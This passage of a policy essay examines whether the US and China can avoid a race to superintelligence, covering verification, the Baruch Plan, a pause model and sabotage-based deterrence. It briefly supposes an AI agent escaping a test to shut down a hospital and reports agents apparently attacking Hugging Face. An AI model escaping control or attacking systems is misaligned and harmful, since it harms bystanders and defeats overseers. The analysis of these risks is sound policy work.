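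There is evidence on the other side too. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has used this example to argue against a ban on superintelligence, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The announcement shows that a large Chinese company is pursuing superintelligence, but it is little evidence of the government's aims. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But a country can try hard to catch up without letting that goal override safety.

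Public evidence can't settle whether China is racing, because a secret project would leave few public signs. China is behind, so its calls for cooperation could be an attempt to slow down the leader. It is clearly competing, but nobody has shown that it is racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may start if it comes to believe that the United States already has.

Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the future of the technology, doubts that the contest is an arms race. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time, she compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with treasure on the far bank. If everyone walks carefully, they can all reach it. Someone who sprints may get there first, but may also break the ice and fall in. A country that builds more weapons than its rival in an ordinary arms race at least has the weapons, but on the ice, hurrying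 can be the losing move even for someone who cares only about himself.

Grace compares AI development to a race across thin ice, where falling through stands for losing control of AI. Whether a runner does better by holding back depends on how thin the ice is, how much danger each extra runner adds, and how bad it would be to arrive second. The comparison is therefore most convincing to people who already think loss of control is fairly likely.

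### What an agreement would have to check

If the United States and China agreed not to build superintelligence, each would want to know where the other's advanced chips were, how its large data centers were using them, and whether any training run was bigger than the agreement allowed. Satellite images can show a large data center and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government would therefore also need inspectors, data reported by the chips, or insiders willing to talk.

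Katzke and Futerman discuss a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think explains why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure the other side is complying, but the more they see, the more they learn about its defenses. A state may prefer an arms race to revealing that much. The problem is worst when a technology looks the same in civilian and military use, and when the whole economy and the armed forces depend on it.

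AI in general has both features, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all of it to fail. They think a treaty covering only superintelligence could work. Building it would require the largest data centers, which should stand out from ordinary ones, and no army or industry can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. A country could also keep the computers that run its military AI away from the sites inspectors visit.

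Inspections don't have to be perfect either. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a secret project. Suppose also that inspectors would find such a project 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a secret project falls to about 8%. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a government terrified of losing would hold back only if its rival was less than about 9% likely to race, so even that government would now hold back, though only narrowly. But if inspectors could find only 30% of secret projects, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to 23%, and the same government would race.

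Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many small sites, or if better algorithms made the runs much smaller. If algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

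Governments could lower the limit on training runs each year, but inspectors would then have to visit more and more ordinary businesses. A pause might slow progress in algorithms, because researchers test new ones by training models, but it probably wouldn't stop it. Verification therefore looks feasible for some years, but not forever. Those years would be valuable only if people used them to learn how to control AI or to build defenses.

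An agreement would also have to account for developers who are behind the leaders. If only the leaders stopped, others would probably catch up within months and could publish their models. Negotiators would have to either set the limit low enough that society could survive everyone having models at that limit, or also restrict open releases of models below it.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once tried to agree on something similar for atomic energy. In March 1946, a group of American officials and advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. They thought inspection alone would fail because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. Under their plan, it would be a violation for anyone else to run such a plant, so inspectors who found one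 would not have to work out what it was for.

That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and then work out the controls. It also refused to give up its veto in an organization where the United States and its friends had a majority. A UN commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

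Under each side's proposal, the other side would have taken the greater risk first. A treaty on superintelligence would avoid part of this problem, because nobody has superintelligence to give up. But the leader would still have to give up its lead, and the follower would have to trust that the leader had stopped. Chips are also much harder to control than atomic plants were in 1946, when there were only a few plants and hardly any civilian industry used them. But governments now have satellites, which make very large projects harder to hide.

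The plan failed during the American atomic monopoly, when the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. Later agreements required less. The 1972 US-Soviet treaty, for example, limited missile defenses and left both sides with their nuclear weapons. This suggests the United States and China may be more likely to agree on a limit than on handing the technology over to someone else.

### When would a pause serve both sides?

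Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each country would gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues test this claim with a game in which a leader and a follower each choose to race or to pause. Racing is faster but brings a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, while pausing removes that risk. A country that pauses can still win, so "pause" here means taking full precautions rather than giving up on superintelligence.

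A country's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −*C* to both of them, whoever caused it. Let *Q* be the chance that a country loses if both make the same choice. If its rival has paused, the country does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*Q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *s* is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718..., and *B* is how much racing improves a country's odds. A country with a good chance of winning anyway has a small *Q* and gains little from racing. The threshold for pausing when the rival races has a similar form but is higher.

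The table applies the formulas to the harshest case, in which the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and capability largely decides who wins.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | *C* at which a joint pause holds | *C* at which the leader pauses even if the follower races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the two are level) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

When the two countries are level, both race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values they face a trust dilemma, where either a joint pause or a joint race would hold. So a moratorium can serve both countries' interests even when losing the race would be terrible, as long as they think losing control would be considerably worse.

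In the last row, if *C* is 2, a leader with an 88% chance of winning pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that a big lead would give a country room to be careful. The leader can slow down, but this gives the follower an opportunity it would not otherwise have. In these formulas, a joint pause is easiest to sustain when the two countries are level.

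A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched countries can sustain a joint pause when *C* is only 0.8. Doubling what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty has almost the same effect. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it sets how much the winner depends on luck rather than capability or speed. When luck matters more, a country gains less by cutting corners.

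Nobody has measured *C*, so the model can't show which case the world is in. It also leaves out war, secret projects and domestic politics, and it assumes that full precautions always work. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the White House has since made winning the race official policy. Roussel and colleagues also say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

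### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people who think a moratorium would fail still want to prevent a race to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, so states would break any treaty not backed by force. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) They would instead have states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence.

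They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the site. Moving a data center underground would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere before it was finished.

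Hendrycks and his coauthors think this situation already exists, whether or not governments have noticed. They want states to make it safer by telling each other what they would attack and when, building data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections that show which projects are harmless.

They have a different plan for terrorists, whom threats may not deter. Governments would keep track of advanced chips and stop smugglers, while AI companies would guard their models' parameters and refuse dangerous requests. If everything worked, malicious individuals would not have the most dangerous AI, and no state would be far enough ahead to dominate the others. The overall plan is one of the few that try to deal with both halves of the dilemma.

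But the two parts conflict. Rivals must be able to get into a project to sabotage it, while keeping AI from terrorists requires strong security. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program is enough to spy on most AI companies. A company that fixed this weakness to keep criminals out could also make it harder for a foreign government to see what it was doing. Security would have to be good enough to stop a terrorist group but not a major intelligence service. That might be possible because intelligence services are much better at hacking, but AI that is good at hacking could reduce that advantage. Inspections could replace some of the spying if both governments accepted them.

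It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and the same data center can switch between serving customers and running AI research within a day. China might act too late if it waited for proof that an intelligence explosion had started, but it might attack an ordinary commercial project if it acted on suspicion. Publishing a threshold for attack would reduce mistakes, but developers could then stay just below it and be ready to cross it quickly.

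Secret sabotage may also fail to deter rivals. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may never realize it was attacked, and an attack it doesn't notice gives it no reason to stop trying. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this ambiguity an advantage because it avoids a diplomatic crisis. Open attacks are a clearer warning but carry a greater risk of war.

Even a government that expected sabotage might find the project worth trying. Suppose it costs $500 billion, the government thinks dominance would be worth $10 trillion, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The expected payoff is still $1 trillion, twice the cost. Sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because the government would lose only money and time, not its country. Rivals could threaten more than the project, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but carrying out such threats against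 a nuclear power would be dangerous. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in a 2025 post that "mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work."

Despite these objections, sabotage may still have some deterrent effect. A government that expects years of delays and leaks may decide that it can't achieve a monopoly and accept inspections instead. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and expect it to give states a reason to become more open with each other. Deterrence could then help enforce an agreement, even if it couldn't replace one.

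### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Katzke and Futerman think the main obstacle to an agreement is political will rather than technology. In the second half of 2026, some people inside the AI companies showed more political will than the US government. In July, company employees published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which called for slower development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

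The first step, outside evaluation, is the easiest because a company can take it alone. Evaluators can report what a company is doing, but they don't slow it down. Coordination between companies would slow them down, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may violate competition law, and American companies can't bind Chinese ones. The plan therefore depends on governments in the end.

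Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", but this is President Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't mean that the two leaders have negotiated over AI far beyond the human level. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to use the name.

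In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that he had earlier suggested that they might discuss uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. Keeping weapons from such groups is probably the most promising subject, because neither government gains if terrorists can make a pathogen.

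An incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack by the other. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, China might think the US government had attacked it. A quick message could stop the crisis from growing. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were probably responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. By November 19, the two countries had not settled the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

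That day, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could restrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* adds that he acknowledged some dangers and said people had to be careful with them, but insisted the United States would not let anyone impose such controls.

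The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. If both governments kept to it, this agreement would limit how their armed forces use AI, but not how capable the AI may become. Bessent did not explain how either side could check whether the other was complying.

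Meanwhile, the United States was trying to hold China back without slowing down itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters would need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. China said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Export controls may slow China, but they also give it reason to think the United States wants to win the race rather than stop it, which makes racing more attractive in a trust dilemma.

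The two governments have therefore begun to cooperate on accidents and misuse but not on the pace of development. McGuire thinks current relations may not allow much more. He still expects talks to help each side understand the risks and gain some confidence in the other. That could make a later agreement easier, but so far neither country has promised to give up anything it would otherwise build.

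### Would joint restraint concentrate control?

If two governments agreed to hold back, they might end up jointly controlling everyone else's AI. How serious this is depends on what they agree to. Under a ban on superintelligence, no one would have its power, but the two governments would still have the best AI below the limit and control most of the chips. They could use the agreement as an excuse to deny chips to other countries, or each could ignore what the other did to its own citizens.

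Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and "small pariah states". Most people would agree about the terrorists, but if two superpowers decided which states were pariahs, they could use the label to punish a country for unrelated reasons. China has said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. This would give smaller countries more say, though permanent members of the Security Council could still protect themselves with vetoes.

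An international body that built advanced AI itself would be more dangerous than one that only inspected others. Corrupt inspectors could leak secrets or ignore a violation, but they would have no superintelligence to use. A body with its own AI could rule the governments that created it, or one of those governments could seize the AI. The 1946 planners wanted to spread atomic plants among different countries so that no country could take them all and the rest would have time to respond if one seized the plants on its territory. Spreading data centers would give less protection, because a government that seized one might be able to copy the model and run it elsewhere.

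Several proposals would limit what inspectors can do. Katzke and Futerman would confine the agreement to the most advanced general-purpose projects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine a project's code on site and tell the other government only whether the project complies. This would protect company secrets and make inspections less useful for spying, but both governments would have to trust the AI.

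Governments can also reduce the danger without giving anyone control. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to make AI do what people intend. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorization, because it didn't want an accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch. Similarly, neither the United States nor China has an interest in the other losing control of a superintelligence. Sharing this research wouldn't stop a race, and might make racing look safer, but a country can start sharing it without waiting for a treaty.

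Any organization that can enforce an agreement faces the question that divided Baruch and the Soviet Union, which is whether major powers should have a veto. A veto lets each power stop the others from using the organization against it, but also lets it block its own punishment if it cheats. Without vetoes, the majority can punish a cheater, but it can also bully a country that has done nothing wrong.

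A joint off-switch for AI chips, like the one Vitalik Buterin proposes, partly avoids this choice. A government that got one of the international bodies to refuse authorization would shut down its own AI along with everyone else's. But it could threaten to do this in a dispute over trade or territory, and the threat would be most effective from the country that depended least on AI. The switch also wouldn't affect chips that someone had secretly built without it.
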